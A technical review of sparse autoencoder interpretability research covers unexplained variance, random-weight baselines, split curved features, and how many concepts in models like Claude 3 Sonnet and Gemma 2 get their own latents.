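Nearly everything that differs from one ordinary token to the next lies in the variance outside PC1, and researchers want the latents to describe those differences. For that purpose, the estimate that 12 to 33% is unexplained is much more useful than the estimate of 0.04%. The variance along PC1 may be at least as important to the model, since the model uses the PC1 signal to direct attention.

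PC1 can also distort the choice of latents to study. Researchers often pick the latents whose removal raises the loss most. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. An SAE can combine latents to form PC1 in infinitely many ways, and each training run settles on a different one. So a researcher who ranks latents by effect may end up studying latents that are specific to one training run. Excluding the latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking removed most of the problem, and these made up at most 4% of the working latents.

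### What the error consists of

The variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained might consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn, or of something that SAEs can't represent at any size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate the two in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means this unexplained variance.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tests whether a simple formula can predict a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error from the activation it reconstructs. The paper uses released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each activation $x$, the error is the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction.

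They first predicted only the error's size. A weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in the squared length of $e$. Larger SAEs also had high errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Some passages therefore remain hard to reconstruct, even though a larger dictionary shrinks their errors.

Next they predicted the whole error vector, using a fixed matrix $B$:

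$$e \approx Bx$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half.

A fixed matrix applied to a model's activations can predict a surprisingly high share of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses in them. If the SAE had learned all the directions in the activations about equally well, the matrix should not be able to predict much of this error. But if the SAE has no latents for some group of directions, the error contains exactly the part of the activation that lies along them, which a matrix can compute. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

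Short reconstructions do not fully explain the predicted error. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations, which a matrix could easily correct. But if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

The part of the error that $B$ can predict is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. If $B$ predicts a share $R^2$ of the error's variance, the nonlinear error as a share of the activations' variance is roughly

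$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{FVU}$$

Suppose an SAE explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations, so its FVU is 0.20. If half of the error variance is linearly predictable, the linear and nonlinear errors each account for $0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10$, or 10% of the variance in the activations.

Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of different sizes. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, as the dictionary grew with the number of active latents fixed, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In the example, a larger dictionary that explained 85% would have a linear error of 5% and still have a nonlinear error of 10%. With that nonlinear error, no dictionary could explain more than 90% without more active latents.

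The features that a larger dictionary would learn must therefore be in the linear error, since nothing else shrinks. To estimate their share, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU as the dictionary grows and extended it to very large sizes. This curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which divides the unexplained variance into three parts:

- **Absent features:** the error that disappears as the dictionary grows.
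- **Linear error:** the linearly predictable error that remains even in a very large dictionary.
- **Nonlinear error:** the error that the matrix can't predict.

The boundary between the first two parts is the least certain because it depends entirely on the extended curve. The nonlinear error also may not stay constant in every layer. It fell somewhat as the dictionary grew in the earlier and later layers tested, but there were too few SAEs for those layers to be sure.

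### Is the nonlinear error really different?

The split between linear and nonlinear error could have been just a mathematical convenience, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the two behave differently. They chose an SAE with about 16,000 latents, for which the two errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with about 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear error also had auto-interpretability scores about five percentage points higher, averaged over 1,000 random latents from each SAE.

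These differences fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary unlearned features, but they are modest and come from a single starting SAE. The new SAE also left more than half of the linear error unexplained, so even this more promising part of the error is hard to learn.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error matters by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each restored about as much as its size would suggest, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. The model's predictions therefore get worse when an SAE drops the nonlinear error, which is also why tools that trace circuits have to include it as error nodes.

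The nonlinear error might still come from the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in one quick step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of the same latents. This reduced the FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on the attention and MLP parts feeding into the layer were somewhat more useful, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

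None of these tests shows what the nonlinear error consists of. It could include structure that SAEs represent badly, such as features that lie on a circle or activity too dense for a sparse code.

### Reconstructed is not the same as understood

Explained variance measures how much of a model's activity a dictionary reproduces with all its latents, including those nobody has looked at. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured how much of the explained variance came from the latents a researcher had interpreted.

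The study used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and a standard test task. Given a prompt of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", the model should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the residual stream at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one.

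On 500 new prompts, the full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance. When Munigety kept only the fifteen latents with the sharpest preference for a name and set all the others to zero, the variance explained fell to 30.7%. These fifteen were the latents interpreted as carrying the task, but another 69% of the variance was in latents that the interpretation didn't mention.

The 99.7% figure comes from prompts that combined 16 names, seven places and seven objects in two orders. This allows only 23,520 different sentences, so the activations vary in far fewer ways than they would on ordinary text, and the figure doesn't show how well SAEs do on such text.

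The 30.7% should also be interpreted cautiously, because each of the fifteen latents responds mainly to one name, so probably only one or two fire strongly on any given prompt. The strongest latent on each prompt explained 25% of the variance and the twenty strongest explained 95%, but these latents differed from prompt to prompt. Munigety also didn't try to interpret the other latents, some of which presumably represent the place or the object and would be easy to describe.

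The result therefore measures what a reader would have learned from an analysis that stopped at the fifteen most striking latents, not the limit of what a person could understand about this activation. The selection even missed latents for names. When Munigety tried eight names that were not in the training prompts, none of the ten most selective latents was dominant for any of them. Three latents that the search had not ranked highly responded most strongly.

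The same measurement would work for any SAE. If $S$ is the set of latents that somebody has adequately described, researchers can compute

$$\hat{x}_S = c + \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

and report its explained variance next to that of the full dictionary. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the described latents account for half of that, the described latents explain about 40%. Quoting the 80% as a measure of understanding would double the true figure.

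The share of latents with good descriptions can't replace this calculation, because latents contribute very unequally. In an SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on the small model Pythia 70M, with 128 latents active on each token, the top 10% of latents held 86% of the total activation. Half of the dictionary could have good descriptions and still explain very little, if most of the described latents were among the other 90%. McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fire more often are slightly less interpretable, so the latents with good descriptions may well account for a smaller share of the variance than of the dictionary.

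A stricter test also checks whether the descriptions are good enough to replace the latents. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2. For each latent, they collected passages on which it fires and cut each passage down to the shortest ending that still activated the latent. They then substituted wildcards for words that did not affect the activation. They used the resulting patterns to predict when the latent would fire and how strongly, then ran GPT-2 with these predictions in place of the real activations.

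In the best case, the model still predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. That is a very weak baseline, and most of what the SAE had reconstructed was lost. Such patterns can capture only particular sequences of words, so good English descriptions might preserve much more.

Natural language autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance. This figure comes closer to measuring what a person could learn, because all of the explained variance passes through readable text, although some of that text is false.

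Researchers would also need to know whether the variance they can explain includes the features that matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

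## Can explained variance be high while important features are missing?

Explained variance weights a feature by how much it makes the activations vary, regardless of how the network uses it. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, $x_1$ with variance 99 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the network's output depends only on $x_2$. A reconstruction that keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with its average has a mean squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so it explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the output. Keeping only $x_2$ would leave the output unchanged, even though it explains just 1% of the variance.

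Running the network on the reconstruction would expose this failure, because $x_2$ matters on every input. This check is much weaker for a feature that rarely matters. If losing a feature raises the prediction loss by 2 on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00002, which would be too small to notice among the SAE's other errors.

### Easy features take up more variance

Trained networks can be lopsided in much the same way. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The networks learned to output both properties perfectly on lists that were not in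 the training data.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the two properties play the same role because each is one linear step from its own output. To measure how strongly the layer represented each property, they predicted the layer's activations from the property's value and recorded the share of variance this explained. The easy property explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to *Representation biases*, the 2025 follow-up. A reconstruction could therefore drop the part of the activations that tracks the hard property and still explain about 95% of the variance, but the network would then fail at half of its job.

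This happens partly because networks learn easy features first. The easy property's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate signals, which account for variance but don't track the final answer. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

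Features that were more common in the training data also accounted for more variance, as did features that a transformer had to output earlier. The pattern held across several kinds of network, but some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed it. The networks were small, and the experimenters chose the features. The tenfold gap shows how far variance and use can diverge, but it is not an estimate of the gap in a large language model.

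### What this does to common analyses

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the two-property network, the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and the hard property made no visible difference. Someone who looked only at these components would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

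Similarity analysis fails more subtly. A researcher measures how alike a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares the resulting table with another network's. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked almost the same as networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

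Regression has a related problem. Neuroscientists often measure how well one subject's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the result as the best score a model could reach. But two subjects may compute the same hard feature in such different ways that neither subject's activity for that feature predicts the other's. A model can then match the supposed best score by reproducing only the features that the subjects represent alike.

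The bias also affects single units. Most units in the two-property network responded to the easy property. Even the units that carried information about the hard property tended to vary more with the easy one, particularly if they were very active. A researcher who labelled each unit by the property that drove it most would rarely label a unit with the hard property.

*Representation biases* takes the argument to its extreme with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this can work. To encrypt a bit $b$, pick a secret odd number $p$ and two random whole numbers, a small $r$ and a large $q$, and compute

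$$c = b + 2r + pq$$

Decryption divides $c$ by $p$ and returns 1 if the remainder is odd or 0 if it is even. With $p = 101$, the bit 1 might become $1 + 6 + 707 = 714$, and the bit 0 might become $0 + 4 + 1212 = 1216$. Their sum, 1930, leaves a remainder of 11, so it decrypts to 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 28, so it decrypts to 0. Both results are correct, since $1 + 0 = 1$ and $1 \times 0 = 0$.

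Nothing about 714 and 1216 shows which one stands for 1. A system that worked this way would use the bits correctly at every step, but an analysis of its activity would find no direction that tracked them. People designed this scheme to hide information, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce anything like it. But the example shows that a system could compute with something that isn't visible in the pattern of its activity.

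### How squared error passes the bias on

An SAE inherits the bias because its training loss measures squared error in the activations. Take a feature that is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with strength $m$, along a direction at right angles to all the others. Giving it a latent of its own removes an average error of

$$p\,m^2$$

If the loss also includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the latent adds an average penalty of $\lambda p$, so it lowers the total loss only when $m^2 > \lambda$. If there are more features than latents, the SAE does best by using its latents for the features with the largest $p\,m^2$. Representing a feature with strength 10 on 1% of tokens reduces reconstruction error 2,500 times as much as representing one with strength 2 on 0.01% of tokens. This calculation doesn't include the feature's effect on the output.

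An SAE with wrong directions can even have a lower squared error than one with the right directions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each, and trained an SAE that could use only five latents at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built by hand from the 50 true features under the same limit.

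The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together. If two features always appear as a pair and only one latent may fire, a latent that points halfway between them reproduces both, while a latent for either one misses the other. In a smaller test with five features, an SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed slightly too few active latents, and training moved it away from that solution.

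The trained SAEs found the right features when the number of active latents matched the true number of features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use allow too few active latents. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, but they propose ways to estimate it from the SAE's directions.

### Tests where the true features are known

In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the features, even though the SAEs had the right size and sparsity for the data. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined an average of 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

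In an easier version where all features were equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. So the activations contained enough information to find them, and the other three designs' failure was not apparent from their respectable-looking reconstruction scores.

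In the harder version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK recovered 43%, and all four designs found almost only the most common features, as the $p\,m^2$ calculation would suggest. A feature that appears in one text in a million could matter a lot to someone looking for dangerous behaviour, and these SAEs would probably have missed it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can appear only when a broader feature is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

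Of these SAEs, Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features badly. It picks its latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The Matryoshka design, which requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, had poor overall reconstruction but the best feature recovery.

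Even Matryoshka's latents were imperfect detectors. They averaged about 0.88 at best on a scale where 1 means a latent fires exactly when its feature is present. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the same activations.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. TopK scored best and Matryoshka worst, which seems to contradict the other team's result. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the different rankings are a reason not to conclude from either study that one design is generally better at finding features.

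### SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tried another approach on two real language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, whose true features are unknown. They trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay random. If an SAE's scores come from having learned the model's features, the handicapped versions should do much worse. There were three:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
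- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and direction can change.

The comparison uses explained variance and two practical tests. Sparse probing measures how well the latents most related to a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession, detect that concept; random guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

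| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Auto-interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their result, obtained with a trained network and randomness in the SAE, complements the finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can score well on networks with random weights.

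"Match" overstates the table's results, because the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test and no single baseline comes close on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen one. Across all the designs, layers and models in the study, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs on each side, the comparisons probably missed some real differences.

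The baselines are also only partly random. Two of the three have a fully trained encoder, which determines when latents fire, and both description scores and probing depend on that. The frozen encoder is the fairest comparison for those tests, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents having a description score above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a true feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

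Another result from Korznikov and colleagues weakens that last objection. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the score for editing from 0.728 to 0.681. A dictionary of nearly random directions can therefore still do quite well on these tests, so such scores are weaker evidence than they seem when a researcher reports them without a baseline.

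Some of the small gaps may come from noise in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on one SAE from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.029 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. For probing with five latents, the threshold was 0.012 and the gap was 0.052. The trained SAE therefore does better on the test with the lower threshold, although the thresholds don't include noise from differences between training runs.

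Chanin also used 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data to check whether the tests track how well an SAE recovers true features. Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well for concepts at least partly within the SAE's reach, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87, but not for rare features outside it, where the correlations were between −0.41 and 0.23. It also stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. On single features, with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

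Two other common tests did much worse. One measures whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, and it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, at several of its settings. Failing to beat a baseline on tests like these would be little evidence against SAEs. Chanin couldn't check description scores or causal editing this way, because both need real language.

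The trained SAEs therefore learn something the baselines lack, which shows most clearly in how well they reconstruct activations and in when their latents fire. It is still unclear how much of what they learn consists of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

### Features that no single latent represents

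An SAE can also reproduce a feature almost perfectly without having a latent for it, when the feature needs more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. A latent reproduces a point at an angle $\theta$ from its own direction with an error of $\sin\theta$. To keep the error below 0.1 everywhere, the SAE needs 32 latents spaced evenly around the circle. Together they explain 99.7% of the variance, but each one represents only a slice of about eleven degrees, or eleven days.

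If two latents may fire at once, four are enough to reproduce the circle exactly, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature that fills $d$ dimensions and a limit of $k < d$ active latents, the number of latents needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

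$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

They also show that a penalty on total activation encourages splitting even when enough latents are allowed to fire. A point halfway between two axes needs an activation of about 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent that points straight at it needs only 1. Adding that latent lowers the loss, even though the SAE could already reproduce the point. This proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

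Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this kind of splitting in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the model's activations for days, years, ages, colours and temperatures lie along curves or curved surfaces. The model seems to use these shapes, because its answer probabilities changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday.

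They then trained SAEs of five designs and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. All of these spread each curved feature over many partly redundant latents, far more than its number of dimensions required. For the feature representing calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others tracked the decade. Together the latents held all the information, but a researcher who read them one by one would find a list of odd detectors and could easily miss that the model has an ordered representation of time.

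Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs arise because each latent captures only a slice of a curve. Two training runs can slice the same curve differently, producing two different but valid sets of latents. Changing one latent pushes the activation off the curve, which would explain why steering with single latents often works badly. It is also hard to describe a slice without knowing which curve it belongs to.

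Curved features add to SAEs' failures but can't fully explain them. In both *SynthSAEBench* and the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, every feature is a single straight direction, and SAEs still failed to recover many of them.

Researchers can try to reassemble split features by looking for latents that fire together, or that do so unusually rarely. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the known groups for temperature and colour this way, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the approach a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

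Dalili and Mahdavi changed the SAE so that its basic unit is a group of directions that switch on together. In GPT-2, they tested whether they could tell from the code for a family of concepts, such as weekdays, which member a text mentions. With at most six directions per family, the grouped SAE identified the right member 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE. But it recovered slightly less of the prediction loss, 98.7% against 99.6 to 99.7%, and its auto-interpretability score was 83%, against 86 to 88%. A researcher choosing between them on those two scores would have picked an ordinary SAE, which splits the weekdays up.

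## How many concepts have a latent of their own?

An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still have no latent for a given concept. Researchers check for missing concepts by making a list of concepts and looking for a latent for each. The share of listed concepts that have a latent is the SAE's concept coverage. Coverage depends on which concepts are listed and on the rule for matching latents to concepts. For example, a loose rule would count a latent that fires on mentions of anywhere in London as a latent for the borough of Camden, but a strict rule would not.

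### Boroughs, elements and vegetables

Templeton and colleagues used a fairly strict rule to decide whether a concept had its own latent in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. A description such as "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" would just pass, but it would fail if "especially" were replaced with "such as".

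Most cases were clearer than that. But the result depends on the description as well as the latent, so a poor description can make a concept look missing. The limit of five can do the same, because the strongest latents on a token often concern punctuation or syntax.

In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found. This seems right, although the model could list the boroughs without having a separate feature for each one at the middle layer, where they trained the SAEs.

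Rare concepts were much more likely to lack a latent. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts were too high for a few words, such as "lead", which is usually a verb.

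Let $N$ be the number of live latents in a dictionary, meaning those that fire at all. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar across the four categories. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest one had.

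Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under this law, the $n$-th most common item in a collection appears about $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If a dictionary covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, so a dictionary ten times as large reaches concepts that are ten times rarer.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the text must grow in proportion to $N$. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would grow in proportion to $N^2$. On these assumptions, a dictionary with 80 times as many live latents would take about 6,400 times as much compute.

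Some of the extra latents divide a concept that the smaller dictionary already covered. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. By contrast, a group of latents about earthquakes appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Changing an SAE's training text may make it easier to reach a rare concept. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's own training text, so we can't tell from the test which of the two a concept must be common in to get its own latent. A commenter on the blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that an SAE trained only on chess data, using a model fine-tuned on chess, learned only latents about chess. The commenter recommends training on many texts that contain the features one cares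 about. This could work well for a known topic such as bioweapons, but someone has to choose the topic first.

### From neighbourhoods to cafés

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the dictionaries had found only a small fraction of the model's features. The largest had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, or more than a billion. The model could also identify Olah, although the researchers were far from finding a latent for him.

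Olah compared these rare features to dark matter. They might be the vast majority of a model's features, but too rare for any SAE of a practical size to find. "Dark matter" here refers to the number of missing features, not to unexplained variance. A billion rare features could account for very little variance.

The extrapolation assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each café it knows about, but several features could identify a café together. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. A thousand latents form about 166 million groups of three, so a model could tell many cafés apart without giving each one a feature. A dictionary may therefore carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own.

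Commenters on the same blog post tried to estimate the number of features from how much a model can memorize. One guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet's activation vectors had about 8,200 dimensions and squared this to get 67 million. Another assumed that a model with 70 billion parameters memorizes 6 billion bits and that each feature takes 12 bits, which gives 500 million. Anthropic has not published the model's size, and the bits per feature are a guess, so neither estimate is very reliable, but both are well above 12 million.

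Olah considers rare features less important because they are uncommon. This is true of each one, but they may add up. If Zipf's law held all the way down, with a frequency of roughly $1/n$ for the $n$-th concept, the concepts ranked between 12 million and 1.2 billion would contribute

$$\sum_{n=1.2\times 10^7}^{1.2\times 10^9} \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln 100 \approx 4.6$$

active features on an average token. Most tokens would then involve several features that are almost never active elsewhere. That stretches a speculative law a hundredfold, so the number could easily be wrong, but it's a reason not to dismiss rare features just because each one is rare.

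### Does the latent fire when it should?

The borough test used one kind of prompt per concept, so a latent could pass it and stay silent on most other mentions of the borough. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, also writing in Anthropic's July 2024 update, distinguish two properties of a latent:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

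Suppose a concept appears in 1,000 passages, and a latent fires on 100 passages, 95 of which contain the concept. The latent's specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is only 9.5%. Machine learning researchers usually call these measures precision and recall.

Specificity is relatively easy to measure, because researchers only have to look at text on which the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate such text from 0 (irrelevant to the latent's description) to 3 (a clean match). The ratings depend on how strongly the latent fires. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues from the published graph that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that the name fits less than 10% of its activations, a share the author estimated by eye.

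To measure sensitivity, researchers have to find the concept in text where the latent may not activate. Someone must decide whether each of a very large number of passages contains a vague concept such as "brain sciences". The passages also have to include the concept in all its usual forms and in realistic proportions, which is hard to ensure if a person or a language model writes the examples.

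Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages, about 20 million tokens, for their relevance to the four concepts discussed first in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Too few of the passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. The other three latents usually did not fire, even on passages rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from regrowing, and the latent for tourist attractions did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

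Some other latents were more sensitive, but often less specific. The one that fired on the most brain science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people. Turner and colleagues also found latents that caught some of the cases the original latent missed, including one that fires near the word "brain", often where the original doesn't fire. They concluded that several latents may represent a concept together, so one latent's sensitivity doesn't show how well the whole dictionary captures it. But even with several latents, they could not account for every clear case.

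In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) got a much more favourable result by leaving descriptions out. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 passages on which it fires and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fired. In a dictionary of one million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer.

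Those failures seem to be real. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

The two studies probably got different results because they defined the concept differently. Turner and colleagues started from a name that a person gave the concept, while Tian and colleagues started from examples that activate the latent, mostly those that activate it most strongly. A latent can respond reliably to a narrow pattern and still miss most of what its label covers. Claims about coverage usually rely on the label, so the less favourable result is more relevant to them.

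Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics stops firing on algebra because the dictionary has a separate latent for algebra. A larger dictionary can therefore have latents for more concepts while each latent fires on a smaller share of the cases that fit its concept.

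The size of the drop is uncertain because the test also has a selection effect. It excludes latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stop firing when the researchers shorten the passage. These filters removed 51% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the test left out most of the rare latents, which are the main reason to build a larger dictionary.

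### Board games, where the answers are known

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids vague concepts by using board games. It includes the chess study mentioned earlier and a similar one on Othello. The models receive only lists of moves. The main set of chess properties has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and the Othello set has 128.

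Their coverage score gives each property its best latent and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

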